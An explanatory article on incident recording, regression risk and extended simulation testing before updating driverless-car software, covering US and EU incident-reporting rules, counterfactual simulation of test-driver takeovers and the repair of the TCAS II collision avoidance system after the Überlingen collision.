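# Incident feedback and extended simulation testing before updating safety-critical AI systems

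## Why updating a safety-critical AI system is risky

A safety-critical AI system is one that can injure people when it fails. Driverless cars are the best-documented example. Operators change these systems often, to fix faults found in use and to add abilities, but a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. So when operators discover a fault, they record what went wrong, find out why, change the system, and test the new version at length in simulation. They release it only if it performs well enough.

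In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi comes to roadworks where a temporary sign closes the right-hand lane. The car misreads the sign as an ordinary merge warning, stays in the lane and stops a few metres short of a worker. Nobody is hurt. Engineers at the company collect several thousand pictures of temporary signs, retrain the component that reads signs, and run the scene again in simulation. This time the car changes lanes in good time. The company must now decide whether to send the new version to its whole fleet.

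The hardware and software that drive the taxi without a human driver form an automated driving system (ADS). The company has approved it for certain roads, speeds and weather, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD includes roadworks, the car failed in conditions it was approved for. If it does not, the car should not have been there, and route planning may be what needs fixing instead. The stop in the closed lane is an incident, meaning an event in use that caused harm, could have caused harm or broke a safety rule. The retrained system is a candidate version, meaning a changed system that the company is considering for release.

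The company's risk with the candidate version is a regression, a fault or loss of performance caused by the change itself. For example, the retrained component might mistake the orange panel on the back of a delivery van for a temporary sign, making the car brake hard in moving traffic. The old version never did that, and a test made up only of roadworks would not reveal the fault.

To judge how often such faults occur, the company needs to know the system's exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Engineers count exposure in miles, hours or demands, where a demand is one occasion on which a system must act correctly. The choice of unit matters a good deal. If a candidate version covers ten thousand motorway miles but passes only two temporary signs, it has plenty of exposure in miles, but the repaired function has faced only two demands.

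*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the international guideline ISO Guide 51 treats some risk as inherent in products. A system counts as safe when its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is below the acceptable level. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo bases its release decisions on this idea. Reviewers ask whether a new release keeps residual risk within targets the company set beforehand. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), safety-relevant software updates go through the same kind of analysis as the first launch. Even an update that improves sign reading needs this analysis because of how learned components change.

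### How a small change spreads

In conventional software, a rule about temporary signs sits in identifiable lines of code, and an engineer who edits them can look up which other parts of the program use them. Edits can still break something else, but the code gives some idea of where to look. A learned component has no such lines. It is usually a neural network, which computes its results using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Many of the same weights help recognise signs, vans and pedestrians, so adjustments that improve the reading of signs also change the response to other things. Most of these changes are harmless, but a few turn a right answer into a wrong one.

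The average error also leaves open which examples the network gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and they measure regression by its frequency:

negative flip rate = (cases where the old model is right and the new model is wrong) ÷ (all test cases)

In a positive flip, the new model gets right a case that the old one got wrong. The gain in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips. Suppose the old sign reader handles 950 of 1,000 test scenes correctly and the new one handles 960. The new reader would have the same accuracy score whether it fixed ten errors and introduced none, or fixed forty and introduced thirty.

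It is normal for an update to fix many errors and introduce many others. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random starting values of their weights. The two were equally accurate, yet they disagreed on about one test image in ten. Training can produce many different sets of weights with nearly the same average error, and the new model's weights usually differ from the old model's unless something forces them to stay close. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) measured negative flips in language models and found that regressions were widespread there too. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) tests the case closest to the hypothetical update, in which the developers of a deployed model gather more data and train again on the old and new data together. The new model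 is better overall but has a high negative flip rate.

The engineers could instead start from the current weights and train further on only the difficult cases. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases degrades performance on earlier ones. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues saw severe forgetting when they retuned an entire driving model on its hard cases. One retuned version scored very well on avoiding collisions but made poor progress along the road because it had become overcautious. It would have looked like an improvement on a safety score alone, but a car that stops needlessly in fast traffic is also dangerous. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of training made a driving model clearly worse, which its developers attributed to forgetting.

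*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general model for interpreting images and text that recognised curbs and rocks in the road, but overlooked them and planned unsafe paths after other developers had adapted it to driving. Adapting a general model to driving is a far larger change than teaching a driving system one more sign, so a small update would probably not have as large an effect. But when Mao and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone, one of their models lost almost as much of its ability to notice rare objects as it did under full retraining. The number of weights an engineer changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour will change.

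In current designs, an edit may affect even more of the system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to fewer, larger models, because the modules had become unmaintainable. If one model detects pedestrians and reads signs, an engineer can no longer argue that a change to sign reading leaves pedestrian detection as it was. Waymo also runs an independent onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that violate them. This should keep some regressions from causing collisions. How many depends partly on where the layer gets its information about the road, since a check that relies on a misread sign will enforce the wrong rule.

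Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues penalized a new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on cases the old one had got right. This cut the negative flip rate by more than half with a very small loss of accuracy. Some regressions remained, and the only sure way to eliminate them is to keep the old model and its fault.

### Why inspection does not find the regressions

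Engineers cannot learn how an update has changed a system's behavior by comparing the old weights with the new ones. They would find many slightly different numbers, with no label linking any of them to delivery vans. A mathematical proof that the new version behaves correctly would be better, but *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) identifies two obstacles. Verification tools could not handle the size and structure of large networks, and there is no clear specification to verify against. Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down what makes a pattern of pixels a temporary sign. Better tools may solve the problem of size, but they will not supply the missing specification.

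A more modest aim is to predict where regressions will occur and test there. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests this approach on successive versions of openly available language models. Sheng and Lu had full access to both versions and looked for measurements that would flag the negative flips, such as the new model's confidence in its answer or the distance between the two models' probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of the distance between the versions helped more often, and no single measure was best across all tasks and updates. The flips were also not limited to questions on which the old model had been unsure. The study used fairly small models answering test questions, which is very different from driving in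 traffic. Still, there is little reason to expect prediction to be easier for a car, since nobody has a complete list of the situations it will face.

People who test driverless cars report the same difficulty. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*, and some said that established safety arguments fit poorly when a model is hard to interpret. None reported a generally effective solution. The remaining option is to run the candidate version through many situations and observe what it does.

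### From incident to release and back

Operators organise this work as a loop. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one version. Song and colleagues assembled a similar loop from their interviews, but nobody has yet tested all of it in an industrial project.

To learn from the incident, engineers need the taxi's data from the roadworks, which a person or a program must pick out from millions of uneventful miles. Waymo uses an automated evaluator called the Critic to flag poor driving, and it also draws on feedback from riders and communities. The engineers must then diagnose the failure. The sign reader may be at fault, but so may a camera facing low sun, or a planner that had the right reading and acted on it too late. Some failures can't be diagnosed this way. One of the testers whom Song and colleagues interviewed described critical faults that appear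 only occasionally and that nobody can reproduce under the same conditions. Engineers who can't reproduce a fault will struggle to show that they have fixed it.

Before they change anything, the engineers carry out an impact analysis, in which they list the parts of the system that the change could affect and decide which safety work to repeat. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, found that this takes so much time that companies may save up several changes and analyse them together. Batching makes it harder to trace a problem to its cause. If a candidate version contains a dozen changes and starts braking for delivery vans, any of those changes could be responsible. Even for a single change, the analysis is difficult with a learned component, because there is no obvious limit to the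 behaviours that retraining might affect.

The engineers then test the changed system in simulation. They replay the roadworks scenario and variations on it to see whether the repair works. They also run a much larger set of situations that don't involve signs, because the manufacturer has to verify that the new element does not affect the unchanged ones. Waymo uses simulated traffic that reacts to the car, because it considers recordings, in which the other traffic ignores what the car does, insufficient.

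At the approval stage, Waymo's reviewers compare the collisions they predict for the release with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, which is one place where a regression should show. They also decide how the release may operate. Favarò and colleagues list several ways to limit residual risk at this point, such as excluding denser fog from the ODD and capping the fleet's mileage. In a staged rollout, the company then gives the version to a small part of the fleet and widens its use as evidence builds. It monitors whether the cars perform on the road as the reviewers predicted, and any surprise goes back to the start of the loop as a new record. Monitoring is needed because a released repair can still fail, as Waymo's fixes for school buses and closed freeways did.

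### Three things called a waiting period

The company waits at several points in the loop. People use "waiting period" to mean a stretch of calendar time, a required amount of failure-free exposure, or a pause to investigate a cause. Each kind of wait should be judged by what it can prove.

A waiting period might require at least two weeks between a version's approval and its release to the whole fleet. The wait provides evidence about the system only through what happens during it. If the cars stay in the depot, the two weeks provide no evidence, and a thousand cars on the road provide far more than ten. The delay can still be useful because complaints take time to arrive and some conditions, such as the first winter fog, are seasonal.

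A developer can require a candidate version to complete a set number of miles, hours or demands without a failure before it is used more widely. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed described release phases with such mileage targets. A failure-free run can support a claim about how often the system fails, and the strength of that claim can be calculated. The claim holds only for driving that resembles real use, and only for the version tested. Jackson and colleagues point out that a change to the code invalidates statistical evidence from earlier miles. Favarò and colleagues describe mileage caps, which instead set a maximum number of miles to limit how much harm an undiscovered fault can do.

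A pause to investigate the cause of an incident has no set length. Waymo's procedures allow the company to suspend its service partly or completely, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) mentions switching a system off on certain stretches of road. After the incident at the roadworks, the company might keep its taxis away from all roadworks until it knew why the car had misread the sign. This would protect people from the known fault immediately, but it would not show whether the repair works. That evidence has to come from the diagnosis and the tests that follow it. The pause would also remove one source of evidence, because the taxis would no longer encounter temporary signs at roadworks.

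## How incidents are recorded, reported and sorted

An operator can only repair the faults it knows about. In the roadworks incident, the taxi hit nothing, so no police officer wrote a report and no insurer received a claim. The company could learn of the stop only from the car's data or from the worker.

### Where the records come from

Onboard logs are the fullest source of incident data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe an ideal log that records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision of a safety component. They accept that this much logging may not be practical. In one large US field trial of warning systems, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added the road layout, lighting and weather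 from the recordings. A commercial fleet drives too far for people to review everything, so engineers set triggers, such as hard braking or airbag deployment, that make the car save the data around that moment. Triggers miss faults that their designers did not foresee, especially those that produce smooth driving.

Without a trigger for crashes, a manufacturer may not learn of one for weeks, as happened to Ford. In early 2024, two Ford cars crashed into stationary vehicles while running BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), notes that Ford's data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. According to Consumer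 Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post and of the other after a month, when investigators got in touch. Driverless fleets usually have better sensors and data links, so they are much less likely to overlook a serious crash, but they can still overlook a near miss.

Records of human interventions include some near misses. California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the test driver. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements from 2014 to 2016, along with 42 accidents. The car initiated some disengagements, while drivers who felt uneasy initiated others as a precaution. The log entries were often too brief to show what had gone wrong. In one case, a Waymo prototype decided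 to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and another car hit the prototype from behind. The log entry for this event could have been "incorrect behavior prediction" or "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". Engineers would know to examine the software if they read the first entry, but might conclude from the second that they had nothing to fix.

Interventions also depend on a driver noticing the problem, which can't happen in a driverless taxi. Remote staff can help when the car requests it, but a car that misreads a sign with high confidence will not send a request.

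The remaining source of incident reports is people outside the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report as its only source, with no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer. Cameras on school buses later recorded more illegal passes, but they cover only the violations they were installed to catch. Complaints are also limited, because a witness has to recognise the error and know where to report it.

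### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting is meant to make up for some of this. In the United States, the main reporting requirement for driverless cars is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to named manufacturers and operators, and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An event counts as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The order also covers another vehicle's collision if the automated car's driving contributed to it, even if the automated car touched nothing.

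The company has five calendar days from receiving notice of a crash to report it if any of these happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing, where the car had an ADS.

Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the fifteenth of the following month. These are crashes expected to cause more than $1,000 in property damage, and less damaging ones in which the ADS car was the only vehicle or struck something. Companies that report late, incompletely or falsely risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

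The taxi at the roadworks would not appear in any of these reports, because it hit nothing. The reports would also miss a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without a collision, even though someone can die as a result. Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that in July 2026 the regulator gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions for driverless cars that were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

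NHTSA considered widening the order and decided against it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it tells critics that near-miss reports would add to companies' workload, and that it has concentrated on the kinds of report that have most informed its investigations. It already expects about 5,400 reports of ADS crashes a year. It also follows complaints and news coverage, and can investigate events that fall outside the order, as it did with the school bus. This is a reasonable defence of the order as a way to find defects quickly, but a much weaker one if engineers or researchers want to use the reports to learn how often a system comes close to causing harm.

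Consumer Reports objected that the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of a crash, and wants any company that can monitor its cars to have a duty to look for incidents. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already includes information from any source, even unverified allegations. But that definition does not help when a company receives no information, as happened at Ford. The NTSB concluded that the database of crashes involving driver assistance probably undercounts them, and it recommended that NHTSA require cars with these systems to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically.

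The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

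The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Even then it will not do much for driverless cars, because the Act's annex lists motor vehicles among the products that the EU regulates mainly through their own sector's laws, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

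US rules for medical devices come closer to covering near misses. The maker of an insulin pump has 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a pump may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Under a similar rule for malfunctions, the stop at the roadworks might well be reportable. But somebody must first recognise the malfunction, and a patient whose blood sugar falls overnight may blame dinner instead of the pump.

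### Confidential reports in aviation

All these duties fall on organisations that may face a recall or a lawsuit over what they report. US aviation also collects reports from individuals. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and close calls, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

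This gives people a reason to describe a mistake that did no damage and that nobody else noticed, and to explain why they made it, which a crash form rarely captures. But the reports are voluntary, so their number depends on how willing people are to write them as well as on how often things go wrong. Investigators also can't ask an anonymous reporter further questions. Driverless cars have no pilot, so the natural contributors would be remote operators, technicians and engineers, who could describe problems that never met a threshold in the company's logs.

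### Sorting the reports

A large fleet produces more records than engineers can investigate in depth, so they have to choose which to pursue. They can start with severity, but the harm an incident caused is a poor guide to the harm it could have caused. In the United States, a scraped bumper costing $1,200 is reportable and a stop just short of a worker is not, although the second is plainly the more urgent fault. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, offers a better method. It rates a hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often cars are in that situation and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm.

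Likelihood is harder to judge from a single report. When NHTSA opened the school bus investigation, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency inferred that similar incidents had very likely happened before. At that mileage, an error that occurs once in a million miles happens about twice a week. A fault can therefore deserve immediate attention even if only one case is known.

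Whether a failure is new also matters, because a new kind of failure exposes a gap in the tests, while a familiar one that returns after a repair shows that the repair did not work. To tell these apart, engineers need to know which software version was driving. The company will know, but outsiders may not, because the US order lets companies claim confidentiality for the version, the narrative and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

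Engineers also group incidents by cause, so that the right team receives them. Banerjee and colleagues used a program to search disengagement reports for phrases that indicated a cause. It filed a frozen software module under computer faults, and a failure to detect the car ahead under recognition. They traced 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. Such labels can be no more accurate than the short reports they are based on, and they remain provisional until someone reconstructs the event.

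Counts of sorted incidents mean little for comparing systems or tracking progress without a measure of exposure. The figures below come from the later of the two reporting periods that Banerjee and colleagues studied. The last column is the second divided by the third.

| Manufacturer | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 123 | 5,170 |
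| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 29 | 141 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |

BMW has the lowest raw count and Waymo has a higher count than Nissan, but Waymo has by far the lowest rate per mile. BMW's figure is based on one event and could easily have been very different, so Banerjee and colleagues left the company out of their statistical analysis.

Rates per mile can still be hard to compare. Between the two periods, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about three quarters, while its accident rate rose from one per 47,000 miles to one per 40,000. The rise could be chance, since there were only 9 accidents in the first period and 16 in the second. The miles may also be of different kinds, such as motorway and city miles. Reporting rules also change: the 2025 version of the US order dropped many minor crashes from reporting, so a fall in reports after that date would not show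 that the cars had improved. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order and warns that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

### What a coarse log hides

Even when the exposure is known, a log can mislead if it records that a failure occurred but not what kind. Salako and Muhammad work out how much this matters for a safety monitor, a component that checks each manoeuvre the main driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive), which may make the car brake unnecessarily, or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative).

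Let P be the probability of a false positive on any one decision and Q the probability of a false negative, so that P + Q is the probability of a wrong decision. Suppose the monitor makes n decisions. A detailed log gives the number of false positives, k₁, and of false negatives, k₂. A coarse log gives only the total number of failures, k. The assessor weighs the possible values of P and Q by how well they explain the log:

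detailed log: P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

coarse log: (P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

The assessor also needs some beliefs about the monitor before seeing the log. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which requires only a few such beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence in a safety claim that is consistent with them and the results. In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one wrong decision in nine billion, and believes that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. The monitor passes if the assessor can be at least 95% confident that its error rate is below a required limit.

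Until a failure occurs, the two logs support the same claim, because there are no failures to classify. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a certain limit, and then makes one error. To regain that confidence, an assessor needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions with the coarse log, but about ten trillion with the detailed log, a thousand times as many. If the assessor cannot rule out that one kind of error is practically impossible, no number of correct decisions is enough.

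A detailed log can leave the assessor less confident than a coarse one. A cautious assessor has to consider the possibility that the monitor meets its target and that nearly all of its rare errors are needless braking. Such a monitor would almost never miss a real danger, so a missed danger in the detailed log more likely means that the monitor is worse than hoped. The coarse log records the same event only as a failure, which the good monitor might have produced by braking needlessly, so it counts much less against the monitor.

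CBI gives the assessor with the coarse log the lowest confidence consistent with the information entered, but it cannot account for a distinction that was not recorded in the log. For logs that already lack this detail, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest result. With two failures, the possible mixes are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. This method is safe, but it may show that the log supports no confidence at all, so recording the type of each failure in the first place is far better.

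If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct and that each decision is independent of the last, which is only roughly true of a car in traffic. They chose their error rates for illustration and did not tie them to crash rates, so the thousandfold gap may not be typical of real cars. The result, like other statistical evidence, applies only to the version tested.

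## How an incident becomes a design change and a test

Once the company has found the stop at the roadworks in its records, its engineers need to save the evidence before the car's computer overwrites it. They copy the sensor recordings, the exact versions of the software and the map, and the software's intermediate results, such as how it classified the sign and which paths it considered. Without these intermediate results, they could not tell whether the software misread the sign or reacted too late.

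They then reconstruct the scene. The car's own data may not be enough, because whatever misled the car may also have spoiled the recording. If glare hid half the sign from the camera, the log shows only the other half. The contractor's site plan and the worker's account can supply what is missing. Air accident investigators also combine sources. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, the German accident bureau (BFU) reconstructed the flights from cockpit recorders, data stored in the collision avoidance equipment, radio traffic and ground radar (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

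### Reproducing the fault

Next, the engineers run the old software on the reconstructed scene to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, they can use the scene to test whether a new version fixes the problem. If the old version drives through without trouble, the reconstruction lacks something that caused the failure, so a new version's passing the same test would not show that the problem is fixed.

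Sometimes the fault appears in only some reruns, perhaps because it depends on exactly when a camera image arrives. Suppose the old version fails one rerun in twenty. A new version that still had the fault would pass a single rerun 95% of the time, and twenty in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Its chance of passing every rerun would fall below 5% only after 59 reruns. It is usually better to find out what triggers the fault and build that into the test, so that the old version fails nearly every time.

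Recreating real events can be hard even with good data. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested a change to airliners' collision avoidance system using encounters that radar had recorded around Boston. They could replicate only about a quarter of the observed sequences of advice to pilots. The change did well on those, but the other three quarters may have differed in important ways.

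Once the engineers have reproduced the fault, they can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time. They might give the planning software the correct reading of the sign. If the car then changes lanes in time, the sign reader is at fault. If it still stops in front of the worker, a better sign reader would not have helped. The engineers can also replace the low sun with cloud, or clean the simulated camera lens.

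### Simulating what would have happened

These reruns are counterfactual simulations, which show what would have happened in a recorded event if the system had acted differently. The method can also show how serious an event was. If a test driver had been in the taxi and grabbed the wheel, nobody could tell from the log alone whether the car would otherwise have hit the worker.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analysed Waymo's driving in Phoenix, Arizona, covering 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each takeover by a test driver, Waymo gave the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just beforehand, along with the recorded sensor data. Waymo then let the software that had been driving at the time continue for a few seconds, and checked whether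 the car's simulated path ran into anyone else's recorded path.

An overlap in simulation did not always mean that a collision would have happened. In one example from Schwall and colleagues, the car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is staying on the pavement, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind, which only repeats its recorded motion, drives into it. A real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues replaced the recorded motion with models of how people avoid collisions, in which the other road user reacts after a delay and then brakes or swerves within human limits. They calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions.

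Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. There were 47 contacts in total, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real collisions that would have been somewhat worse without the test driver, so the researchers counted the worse version. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and none would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

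Counting only real collisions would therefore have missed more than half of the collisions the software would have had without a test driver. In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on while another car tried to pass it on the right. A test driver prevented each one, but the pattern gives engineers a specific manoeuvre to work on.

The figure of 29 is still an estimate. The models produced one fixed response to each situation, but a distracted driver reacts later than an alert one, and a small difference in delay can determine whether two cars touch. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that better models might change some outcomes. The simulations are short, which limits the error because a driver can do only so much in a few seconds.

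These results describe Waymo's software in 2019. Its vehicles have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so the company has many more real outcomes to count and depends less on estimating what a test driver prevented. Counterfactual simulation is still useful for studying near misses and for testing how a candidate version would have handled a past event.

### Choosing what to change

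Suppose the engineers find that the sign reader misread the temporary sign because its training data included few like it. The obvious repair is to add more such signs and retrain. This could help at every site with similar signs, but it may also make the sign reader less accurate away from roadworks.

They could instead write a rule that makes the car slow down and leave the lane whenever it detects an orange sign it can't classify. A rule is easier to inspect than a retrained network, but this one might make the car swerve away from orange delivery vans. Correcting the map would be even quicker. If the company marks the lane as closed, every taxi will avoid it within hours, but the correction helps only at that site and becomes wrong when the contractor moves the barriers.

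Remote staff could confirm each lane closure before a car proceeds, if the company made its cars request confirmation automatically at all known roadworks. Excluding roadworks from the operational design domain (ODD) would protect people soonest, as long as the car can recognise roadworks without the faulty sign reader.

The company could combine these measures. It could exclude roadworks at once, correct the map where it knows of closures, and retrain the sign reader while the exclusion is in place. It would lift the exclusion once the retrained version had passed its tests.

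### From one event to a family of tests

A candidate version that passes the recorded event has handled only one sign, at one distance, in one kind of light. To find out whether the fix works in other conditions, the engineers vary the scene. They might use four approach speeds, five distances at which the sign comes into view, three moments at which the worker steps towards the lane, and four kinds of visibility (clear, low sun, rain and dusk). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 tests.

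The engineers have to decide in advance what counts as a pass, because in some variants the car can't stop in time. A car at 40 mph needs about 20 metres to stop even with hard braking, so if the sign and the worker appear 10 metres ahead, the fair requirement is that it brakes as hard as it can. The engineers also need scenes with a genuine merge warning, where the car should stay in its lane for the moment. Otherwise a version that changes lanes at every orange sign would pass every test.

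Developers who can see all the tests may overfit, meaning that they tune the system to those particular cases. Suppose a separate team keeps the 60 dusk variants hidden, and the candidate version passes 178 of the 180 visible tests but only 31 of the 60 hidden ones. The developers have mostly taught the car to read this sign in daylight. A hidden sample picked at random from all 240 might not have revealed this, because nearly every hidden test would have closely resembled a visible one. Hiding a whole condition, such as dusk or another contractor's style of sign, is more informative.

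A hidden test also loses its value once developers have used its result to adjust the system, so the testers then need a new one. For a similar reason, Schwall and colleagues did not rerun the 2019 takeovers on Waymo's newest software. Its developers had already learned from those events, so the researchers judged that good results could mislead readers.

Old tests are worth keeping because a later update can reintroduce an old fault. Waymo adds takeover events to a library of scenarios for testing future software. Passing these tests shows that known faults did not recur in the recorded conditions, but it does not establish that a repair will work on the road, as Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates.

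### A complete case from aviation

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. When both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. Repairing TCAS II after the Überlingen collision took many years and several attempts, even though it follows written rules that engineers can read and so should be easier to repair safely than a learned component.

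On 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich noticed too late that a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet, and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board. Besides these errors, BFU blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on using TCAS, and an air traffic company that had for years tolerated only one controller working on quiet nights.

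The software also had a fault. Version 7.0, then in use, could reverse its advisories if a situation got worse, which here would have meant telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev descended. But it would not reverse them while converging aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains, and these two descended almost level with each other. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) describes a second weakness. Each unit predicted its own aircraft's path as if the crew were obeying the advisory, even when they were doing the opposite.

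Analysts working for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had predicted the problem from simulations in early 2000, according to *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008). The problem contributed to a near-collision in Japan in January 2001 that injured people. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 incidents, and everyone who ran a programme to look for such events had found them.

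The analysts based their estimate of the danger on one large airline, which had two such events in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 per million hours. They estimated that each event had a 0.46% chance of ending in a collision. Multiplying the event rate by this probability gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or about one every four years in European airspace. Because the event rate was based on only two events, the true rate could have been an eighth of the estimate or nearly four times as high, but even the low end of that range meant about seven events a year.

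The first proposed repair, from 2000, let a unit detect that its own crew was flying against the advisory. According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), it worked in only about half of the cases. When two units coordinate, only the one with the lower identification address may start a reversal, so the repair did nothing if the disobeying crew was in the aircraft with the higher address. It could therefore solve one encounter but not another with the same speed, altitude and timing. It also made another class of encounter worse.

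Chabert's team built families of tests for the revised repair by slightly changing the climb rates, speeds and altitudes in known encounters and keeping the versions in which the aircraft came within 200 feet of each other vertically. They replayed four real events, including Überlingen, and ran more than 1,000 other recorded encounters to look for side effects. They also simulated crews who responded slowly, too aggressively or not at all.

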